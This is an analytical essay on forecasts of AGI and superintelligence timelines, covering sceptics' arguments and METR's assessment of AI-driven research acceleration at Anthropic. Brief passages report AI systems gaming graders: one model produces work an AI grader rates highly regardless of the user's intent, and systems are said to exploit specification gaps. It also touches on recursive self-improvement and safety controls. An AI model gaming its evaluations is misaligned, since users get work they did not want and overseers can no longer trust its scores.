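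The institute also asked a question more directly relevant to godlike AI: how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance of level 8 and an 11% chance of level 10. Superforecasters gave level 10 an 8.5% chance. An AI that had transformed the world beyond human control would presumably belong at level 10, so most of this panel see godlike AI by 2040 as a serious possibility but much less likely than not.

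Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions, gives the earliest dates in the middle group. Its question on the "first general AI system" has about 1,800 forecasters. According to the Longterm Wiki, a system must pass a very demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, and be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car. The robotics requirement could delay a positive answer until years after AI has mastered office work.

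The median for this question was September 2032 in mid-March 2026 and October 2032 in late July. Another version of Metaculus's question list, whose date is uncertain, gives 8 November 2030. For a "weakly general" system, which has to pass much easier tests, it gives September 2027, with an interquartile range of September 2026 to November 2029. If this version is the latest, forecasters moved their median date for general AI almost two years earlier in the second half of 2026. Adding Alexander's intervals to a date of 2030 or 2032 would put superhuman AI in the mid-to-late 2030s, or a few years later if the delays are independent.

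Forecasters may also settle on this range partly out of habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that people have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The evidence is a small set of predictions, and AI Impacts' respondents have not followed the pattern, since their median was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 in 2024. But fourteen years is close enough to the 15-to-25-year range that an estimate with no stated method, like the anonymous one for godlike AI, deserves some suspicion.

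### Arguments for a date near 2040

Limits on computing power are a major reason for Alexander's later dates. He expects a worldwide compute shortage around 2028 and thinks it could slow algorithmic progress more than people expect. He prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's partly because he cannot entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that the shortage will not matter much.

A moderate slowdown could turn a forecast for the early 2030s into one for about 2040. Suppose that effective compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2028, and that superintelligence needs three more years of growth at that rate. If growth continues at that rate, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2031. If growth instead falls to 1.5-fold a year because chip factories and power stations cannot keep up, the same amount of growth takes just over ten years, and superintelligence arrives in early 2039. The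 size of the slowdown is an assumption, and AI that is very good at improving software might make up for the missing hardware. Still, someone can accept most of the case for short timelines and reach a date near 2040.

Other delays could come from skills that benchmarks miss. Like Kokotajlo, Alexander names continual learning as a possible limit, and suggests that the notes current systems keep for themselves may be a poor substitute. Progress may also slow near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. AI's abilities are also uneven, so a system could beat experts in a contest and still make mistakes that ruin a long project. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% were confident that current methods would be enough.

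Such gaps matter more under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires AI to excel in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the hardest one. An AI that had mastered 95% of occupations would not count, even if it had transformed most of the economy and much of military intelligence work. Some of the difference between the panel's 2050 and Alexander's 2034 probably comes from their definitions rather than from different expectations about the technology.

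Godlike AI faces a further obstacle because people usually have to use one generation of technology widely before they find the ideas for the next. Alexander reasons that if each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence could fit a century of progress into a year. He also gives the counterargument that progress has already sped up enormously, with humanity discovering more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century after 4100 BC.

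Finally, some people choose a middle date because they distrust their own models. Alexander allows for being "fundamentally wrong about everything", and for the fact that some well-informed people expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology. This is sensible, but it can produce a median date that almost nobody expects. For example, a forecaster might give a 45% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030, a 45% chance that it comes after 2055, and spread the remaining 10% evenly over the years between. Her median would be about 2043, but she would think superintelligence very unlikely to arrive within five years of that date, so a planner who took 2043 as her prediction would prepare for the wrong period.

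### The evidence of autumn 2026

The main objection to these forecasts is that most are out of date. AI Impacts' respondents answered two years ago. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in the spring and Alexander had answered by June, months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to that acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had considered extreme.

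There were already signs that the panel was too cautious. In the spring, its experts expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less. This is a reason to think the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050 are probably too late, although we cannot infer from errors over 18 months how wrong a forecast for the 2040s will be.

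Alexander's own method also implies earlier dates. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's numbers, which in November shifted to about three years sooner. If Alexander moved his AGI dates by the same amount and kept his intervals, he would predict superhuman AI between about 2035 and 2040. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is a reason to shorten the intervals, which could make the dates earlier still.

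People who still favour the middle range can reply that METR's estimate is uncertain. Its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and at 1.3 the acceleration would be close to what some forecasters already expected for this year. The Cybernews poll also suggests that newer evidence has not persuaded everyone. Most respondents still thought a breakthrough was needed when they answered in October, after a summer of striking results, though they had not seen METR's November report.

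A better reply is that faster research was never the main point in dispute. Alexander called the effect of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, because nobody knows what happens when there is far more research talent than compute. Self-improvement could "fizzle out completely" or make progress nearly vertical. One company doubling its research speed while its chip supply is still growing does not show which will happen once chips are scarce.

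This reply keeps a date near 2040 reasonable, but the date then depends on a slowdown that has not yet appeared in the data. Older surveys add little support, since their respondents were not weighing the same evidence. If research keeps accelerating through the compute shortage that Alexander expects around 2028, the case for the late 2030s and 2040s will be much weaker. A clear slowdown would make those dates much more credible.

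The table below puts the estimates side by side. The years are approximate and count from December 2026.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Date of forecast | Years from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | November 2026 | 1 or less |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | Uncertain, probably 2026 | Under 1 |
| Cybernews poll | AGI, at the level of a well-trained person | About 2029 | October 2026 | 2 to 3 |
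| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotics | November 2030 | Uncertain, probably 2026 | 4 |
| Metaculus, earlier value | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 | July 2026 | 6 |
| Alexander | AGI, able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | By June 2026 | 8 |
| Alexander, calculated from his figures | Superhuman AI | About 2038 to 2043 | By June 2026 | 12 to 17 |
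| Unknown | Godlike AI | About 2040 | Unknown | 14 |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | December 2024 | 16 |
| Alexander, calculated from his figures | Bostromian superintelligence | 2044 to the mid-2050s | By June 2026 | 18 to about 29 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | April to May 2026 | 21 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | April to May 2026 | 24 |
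| AI Impacts | Automation of every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 | 72 |

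## The case for several decades, or for a different kind of AI

The best-known sceptics seldom give a date for superintelligence. They mostly argue about methods, obstacles and costs. The late survey medians, 2047 to 2050 for AGI, come from panels. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think companies are building the wrong kind of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think even very capable AI would take decades to change the world, while Toby Ord and Andrej Karpathy have given reasons to expect slower progress. Someone can accept any one of these arguments without the others, and the events of 2026 have weakened some more than others.

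### LeCun on language models and the physical world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In November 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs. He considers large language models (LLMs) a dead end for superintelligence, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026). LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text by predicting the next word. LeCun accepts that they are useful and becoming very good at writing code, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", as quoted in The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

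One of LeCun's reasons is that text contains too little information. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that, at a summit in India in February 2026, he put all the public text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. At eleven waking hours a day, that is about 16,000 hours of vision at a little under two megabytes a second. He concludes that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. But one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so most of those bytes are redundant, and children who are born blind still grow up intelligent. AI companies also train their models on images now.

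He also thinks predicting words is the wrong way for an AI to learn how the world works. A language has a limited stock of words, so an LLM can give a probability to every possible next one. Video of a street could continue in far too many ways to list, and most of the detail, such as the movement of each leaf, is unpredictable and doesn't matter. LeCun wants "world models" instead, which learn from video and sensors to predict the important features of what happens next and ignore the rest. A machine with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. LeCun says AI agents need this ability and LLMs cannot have it.

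OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made that last claim hard to defend in its general form. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The best model scored about 0.5% when the nonprofit ARC Prize released the test in March. Six months later Astra scored up to 99.9%, and it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected humans to keep their advantage in the number of actions they needed. Astra's notes were a world model, though of a very small world, and recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in which order.

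Astra reached 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next, but only 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the extra software and 35.2% without it. Another of LeCun's complaints is that LLMs lack persistent memory. Engineers can apparently supply much of that memory from outside the model, at least for the length of a game. This still falls short of how people learn, because the underlying model learns nothing permanent by playing.

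LeCun's position is stronger when applied to the physical world, which is much less predictable than a game with fixed rules. In Seoul on 12 October, after Astra's release, he pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a job without training for it, or a car that can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

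Astra has made some progress with robots too. It briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models that companies had built for the purpose, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. But it stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which is far too slow for most tasks. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described an experiment in which researchers gave models a simulator with some of the real physics missing. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 coped at their default settings by measuring where the simulator was accurate, while older models failed.

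So LeCun may well be right about robots, but that would not rule out an early superintelligence. AI research is largely code and mathematics, where he agrees LLMs are strong, and a SAR would not need to drive a car. If LLMs can automate enough of that research, they might help invent the world models he thinks should replace them.

His argument also doesn't give a date. In February he described human-level AI as years away, and he has raised $1.03 billion to build the alternative himself. If he succeeds soon, superintelligence could arrive early by a different route. His argument supports a date several decades away only if the alternative also takes a long time to build. There is some precedent for that. In *The AI Illusion*, Roberto Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and other speech researchers promised natural conversation with machines within a few years, and kept promising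 it for decades. Meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks LLMs learn statistical patterns that resemble intelligence but do not amount to it. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, argues that general intelligence means competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on well-known tests cannot establish this. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus cited a test in which it still struggled to follow the rules of chess. He has long wanted developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

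Astra therefore supports part of Marcus's argument. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepted that Astra was probably a genuine advance, and felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of the games it played. He wrote that the key question was how robust this ability is, and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

Reliability matters so much because small error rates add up over a long job. If a task has 100 steps and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task without a mistake only 37% of the time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that some of METR's data fitted a similar pattern, with a roughly constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. With METR's 3.1-hour horizon for Mythos at an 80% success rate, Ord's assumption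 gives:

chance of success = 0.8^(task length in hours ÷ 3.1)

A model would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks up to about eight minutes long. This is a rough extrapolation, and a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better. But it shows how a model could impress people by completing a three-hour task and still be unfit to run a power station unsupervised.

In many jobs it is also hard to tell whether the system has done what its user wanted. Jay Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, argues that pure mathematics is the best case for AI, because a theorem already states the goal precisely and software can check the proof. For most other work, somebody has to write the specification, and a system may exploit any gap in it. Kruer says a typical processor design project has about three specification and testing engineers for every design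 engineer. If he is right, AI could do most of the designing and still leave people with most of the work. His argument is weaker where AI can also write and test the specification.

Astra's published scores are roughly what one would expect if kruer and Marcus are right:

| Test | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, with preserved reasoning | Work out unfamiliar games | 99.9% |
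| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Work out unfamiliar games from its own notes | 62.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow with many steps | 41.4% |

The mathematics score is OpenAI's own, as reported in Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), and the computer and office scores come from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The order of the scores has limited meaning because the tests differ in difficulty and a careful human might not score 100% on all of them. The lower scores may also rise quickly. On the computer test, OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long.

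A newer model still has the problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solved extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. It was also good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not it did what the user wanted. He thinks AI that might soon automate AI research should not have this combination. His assessment is based on users' impressions rather than a controlled test, but it fits Marcus's complaint that the systems still follow instructions poorly.

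### Whether benchmarks were ever the point

It is no longer credible to say, as sceptics once did, that LLMs cannot do advanced mathematics or learn the rules of a new environment. People used to cite LLMs' difficulty with mathematics as evidence that they could not reason, according to *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*. OpenAI has since given Astra a batch of open mathematical problems, and it solved ten of them. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and 14 months later the test was nearly solved. ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in only six months.

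Sceptics reply that they never equated intelligence with passing a benchmark. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to a 2007 definition that already required an agent to achieve its goals across a wide range of environments. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the AI Futures Project, that they expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon and perhaps still fail at mundane tasks. Both things have happened, so these sceptics, at least, did not invent their reply afterwards.

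Still, a sceptic who dismisses every test that AI passes should say what would change his mind. Marcus has done so in ten criteria he drew up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He thinks Astra may meet one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the criteria describe superintelligence rather than AGI. That objection is fair if the question is whether AGI already exists, but such criteria make the list more useful for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, since a system that met most of them would be a warning that it was close.

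### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but over decades and under human control. Much of their argument would still hold if LeCun and Marcus were wrong about LLMs.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages by which a technology comes to affect society. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as a better LLM. Application turns those capabilities into products that do a particular job reliably. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society, as organisations change their staff, rules and habits to use them. Invention can be very fast while diffusion stays slow. American factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had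 to redesign the buildings and the work around small electric motors instead of one big steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to be longest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases.

They object to the term "superintelligence" because it assumes that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could leave people far behind, and that power would follow. They prefer to ask about power directly, meaning the ability to change the world. Humans became powerful through tools and institutions, and they will have AI tools as well, so an AI system should be compared with people who also use AI. Greater intelligence also may not help much with some tasks, such as forecasting elections, whose outcomes depend on too many accidents for anyone to predict perfectly.

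As a planning concept, superintelligence also leads governments towards policies that Narayanan and Kapoor think are dangerous. A government that expects one may try to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They doubt that this would work for long, and think it would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those few companies' security. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent harm, limit it and recover from it. Their proposals include:

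- stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, including defences that use AI
- incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more openness from AI companies
- ordinary engineering controls on AI systems, such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shutdowns
- competition and openly available models, so that no single failure affects everyone

Most of these measures would be useful even if superintelligence came early, though openly available models might not be.

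The authors still hold their position but have since clarified it. *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, from September 2025, explains that they do not think AI is unimportant or its effects predictable. In the joint statement with the AI Futures Project, they agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how likely that is.

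The diffusion argument is weakest for AI companies themselves. Anthropic can adopt its own new model the day it is ready, without waiting for regulators to approve it or customers to learn to use it, and METR's November report suggests that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed. If the feedback loop runs inside a few companies, slow adoption by hospitals and factories will not delay it much. Slow adoption would still delay the effects on everyone else, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy in 2035 even if superintelligence had already arrived.

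The attack on Hugging Face in July is another test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they rely on ordinary security to keep AI under control. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed OpenAI's "leaky" test environments. If he is right, the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have stopped the attack. But a leading AI company failed to apply them properly, which is a reason to doubt that thousands of less expert organisations will.

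Armed forces are probably among the slower adopters. The AI policy researcher Andrea Castagna argues in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that a government with a superintelligent computer for military work could not necessarily fit it into twenty years of strategic documents. But AI may need to spread very little before an attacker can use it. OpenAI says that during testing Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs code in Google's browser. One hostile group could use such an ability against many countries, while defenders would have to repair a very large number of machines. Slow diffusion therefore gives a government less time to prepare for cyberattacks than for changes in the economy.

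### Ord and Karpathy on slower progress

Ord argues that AI companies are running out of cheap ways to turn computing power into better models. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the returns have always been poor. Under an early scaling law from OpenAI researchers, a model's error is inversely proportional to computing power raised to the power of about 0.05. Halving the error therefore takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. Companies could still make fast progress because they started with small budgets and increased them enormously.

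From 2024, much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for solving them. Ord examined OpenAI's charts for its o1 model in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Raising the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much computing power when the model used it to think for longer, but 10,000 times as much when OpenAI used it for reinforcement learning.

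Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning were affordable while it was a small part of the total cost of training. Suppose a company spends 100 units on initial training and 1 on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold adds about 9% to the total. Once the company spends 100 on each, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Letting models think for longer avoids this problem but makes every use of them more expensive.

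Ord does not seem to have withdrawn the argument, though the models of 2026 improved faster than a simple reading of it would suggest. His figures for reinforcement learning come from a single model released in 2024, and better algorithms can get more out of the same chips. OpenAI's own charts, presumably chosen to flatter its November models, show them matching Anthropic's at a much lower price. If AI is now speeding up the search for better algorithms, costs could keep falling. Ord's argument will face a harder test from 2027, when raising spending on reinforcement learning will raise companies' total costs by nearly the same proportion.

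Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led work on Tesla's self-driving software, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. That date, around 2035, is close to Scott Alexander's median and much earlier than the survey panels' dates. He thought agents still lacked several abilities they would need, including continual learning. At Tesla he had also found that each further "nine" of reliability took about as much work as the one before. If a system works 90% of the time today and each nine takes two years, it will reach 99.99% in six years, although a demonstration might look perfect much sooner.

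He has changed his mind about at least one part of this. In the October interview he said that coding agents had been little help with his latest project. In January 2026 he wrote that agents' share of his code had risen from about 20% in November to 80% in December. He does not appear to have published a new date for AGI. He could consistently keep the old date, because his argument about reliability applies to more than programming. But coding was the area where he had the most direct experience, and it changed within weeks.

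Progress could also slow because investors stop paying for it. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus cited a report that one family of Claude models had cost $10 billion to develop. If that cost tripled every year, it would reach $270 billion in three years. Marcus also noted that in the six months to 13 November, Nvidia's share price had fallen 29% and the share price of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had fallen 54%. He has been warning of a crash since 2023 and admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. A crash now might delay the largest training runs by several years, but companies would still have the chips they had installed and could keep improving their software. Investors would have to stay away long after the crash for funding alone to delay superintelligence by several decades.

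## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon and those who expect it around 2040 or later now disagree mainly about whether AI has begun to speed up AI research and whether that speed-up will grow. If AI has doubled one leading company's pace and the effect keeps growing, superintelligence before 2030 becomes plausible. A date around 2040 is easier to defend if the doubling is a one-time gain or partly an artefact of how the company tests its models.

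### The feedback loop and its limits

Recursive self-improvement at an AI company starts when its models write code, launch experiments and analyse results that help researchers train a better model. Anthropic tracks this on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person oversees it. In August 2026, 26% of the company's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. More than 90% involved AI at least as a collaborator, but no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

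AI can speed up coding much more than it speeds up research. Suppose a team spends 40% of its time writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 64, or about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would still take 60 days, because the team would have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and interpret the results.

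Experiments also need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for the company's overall progress to double. She thinks software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, since training runs would not grow any faster than before. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally to software progress, then, measured against their normal levels:

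pace of software progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the pace of research with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to roughly tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

The equal weighting is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If experiments mattered far more, the pace might rise only with the fifth root of labour. Ten times the labour would then make software improve 1.6 times as fast, and tripling the pace would take more than 240 times the labour. Nobody claims an uplift that large. So if AI really has doubled Anthropic's progress, the shortage of chips for experiments must be a weaker limit than many sceptics assumed, at least for now.

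Even a constant tenfold uplift would not keep progress at double speed for long, and the pace would drift back towards normal. Suppose that software efficiency normally doubles every year, and that each doubling needs twice the research effort of the last to take the same time. Growth in chips and staff has supplied that extra effort. If software improves three times as fast, it doubles three times a year, so effort has to grow eightfold. Chips and staff still supply a factor of two, so AI has to supply the other factor of four. By the square-root rule, the labour uplift would then have to grow sixteenfold every year. These numbers are only illustrative, but the faster pace lasts only if each new model raises the uplift enough to produce the next improvement just as quickly.

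Research judgement may be the hardest part to speed up. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test of this judgement, which METR published in July 2026. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible, and its contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

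METR then set six AI models to improve on the contest's 78th record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The best model was more cost-effective than people only on budgets up to about $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. Newer models might do better, but people had already found the easy gains in this contest, as they have in most research at leading companies.

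### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and Anthropic's spending on AI agents. They interviewed about fifteen key employees and met often with two researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

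METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The METR staff on the project disagreed among themselves, but most concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

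METR's estimate depends on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that including these newer models makes METR's figure higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave when it released Haiku 5.5. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

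METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in the pace as of October 2026. This figure does not apply to all of the past year's gains, because METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

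Lifland and colleagues turn these two estimates, a twofold acceleration and an 80% share, into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This figure follows if the causes multiply each other. AI then contributes a factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2 to the power of 0.2, or about 1.15, which together give 2. Adding the causes instead would give 1.8, so the choice of method matters little.

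The inputs matter much more. If the share stays at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration puts AI's part between 1.2 and 2.4. If AI accounts for only 55% of a twofold acceleration, still a majority, its part falls to about 1.5. The forecasts for 2027 that start from 1.7 are subject to all of this uncertainty.

METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high. AECI consists mostly of tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress may be faster on those than on other tasks. Anthropic's growth may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the recent pace look faster. If the company's normal rate were 25% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration would shrink from 1.9-fold to 1.5-fold.

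Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks much of the acceleration in public data was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, but their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. Their finding may be consistent with METR's, which ruled out only an acceleration in training compute. A company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without training its models on more chips.

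The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

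The result matters for Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already had.

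METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration in AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders who rely on a company's published reports may therefore learn of a change months after it happens.

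### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material, and the conclusions did depend on it. The redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge for themselves whether scarce chips will soon slow the company down.

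Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give other companies a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable if the acceleration is real and dangerous. But the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

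METR has some protection against pressure from Anthropic because it relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. But it depended on Anthropic's staff to collect and explain much of the data, at a time when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Access may improve next year. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems, similar to what its own risk staff have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design. Redacting design details could still hide the cause of an acceleration if it came from a new design.

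### How much faster researchers feel

Cotra notes that the 12-fold productivity gain Anthropic staff reported is close to the tenfold uplift in her calculation. But the staff figure comes from quick, informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence.

Programmers have misjudged how much AI speeds up their work before. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks on which they could use it had taken 19% longer. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is poor evidence of AI's effect in 2026. The programmers' error is still a reason to distrust polls that ask people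 how much AI speeds up their work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November edition, reports on a more careful question, which asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with AI and 60% of its people gets as much done as the whole team would without AI, each person is doing about 1.7 times as much. Giving up 30% of compute implies an uplift of only 1.4 by Cotra's square-root rule.

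An uplift of 1.7 would make software improve about 1.3 times as fast. If software normally supplies half of all progress, overall progress would be only about 15% faster. This is a rough calculation, and researchers may have been reluctant to give up colleagues' jobs. Anthropic's best models may also be more useful than OpenAI's. Still, the gap between 1.7 and 12 is too large to settle with more polls. A new randomised trial with current models would be much more convincing.

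### What time horizons measure

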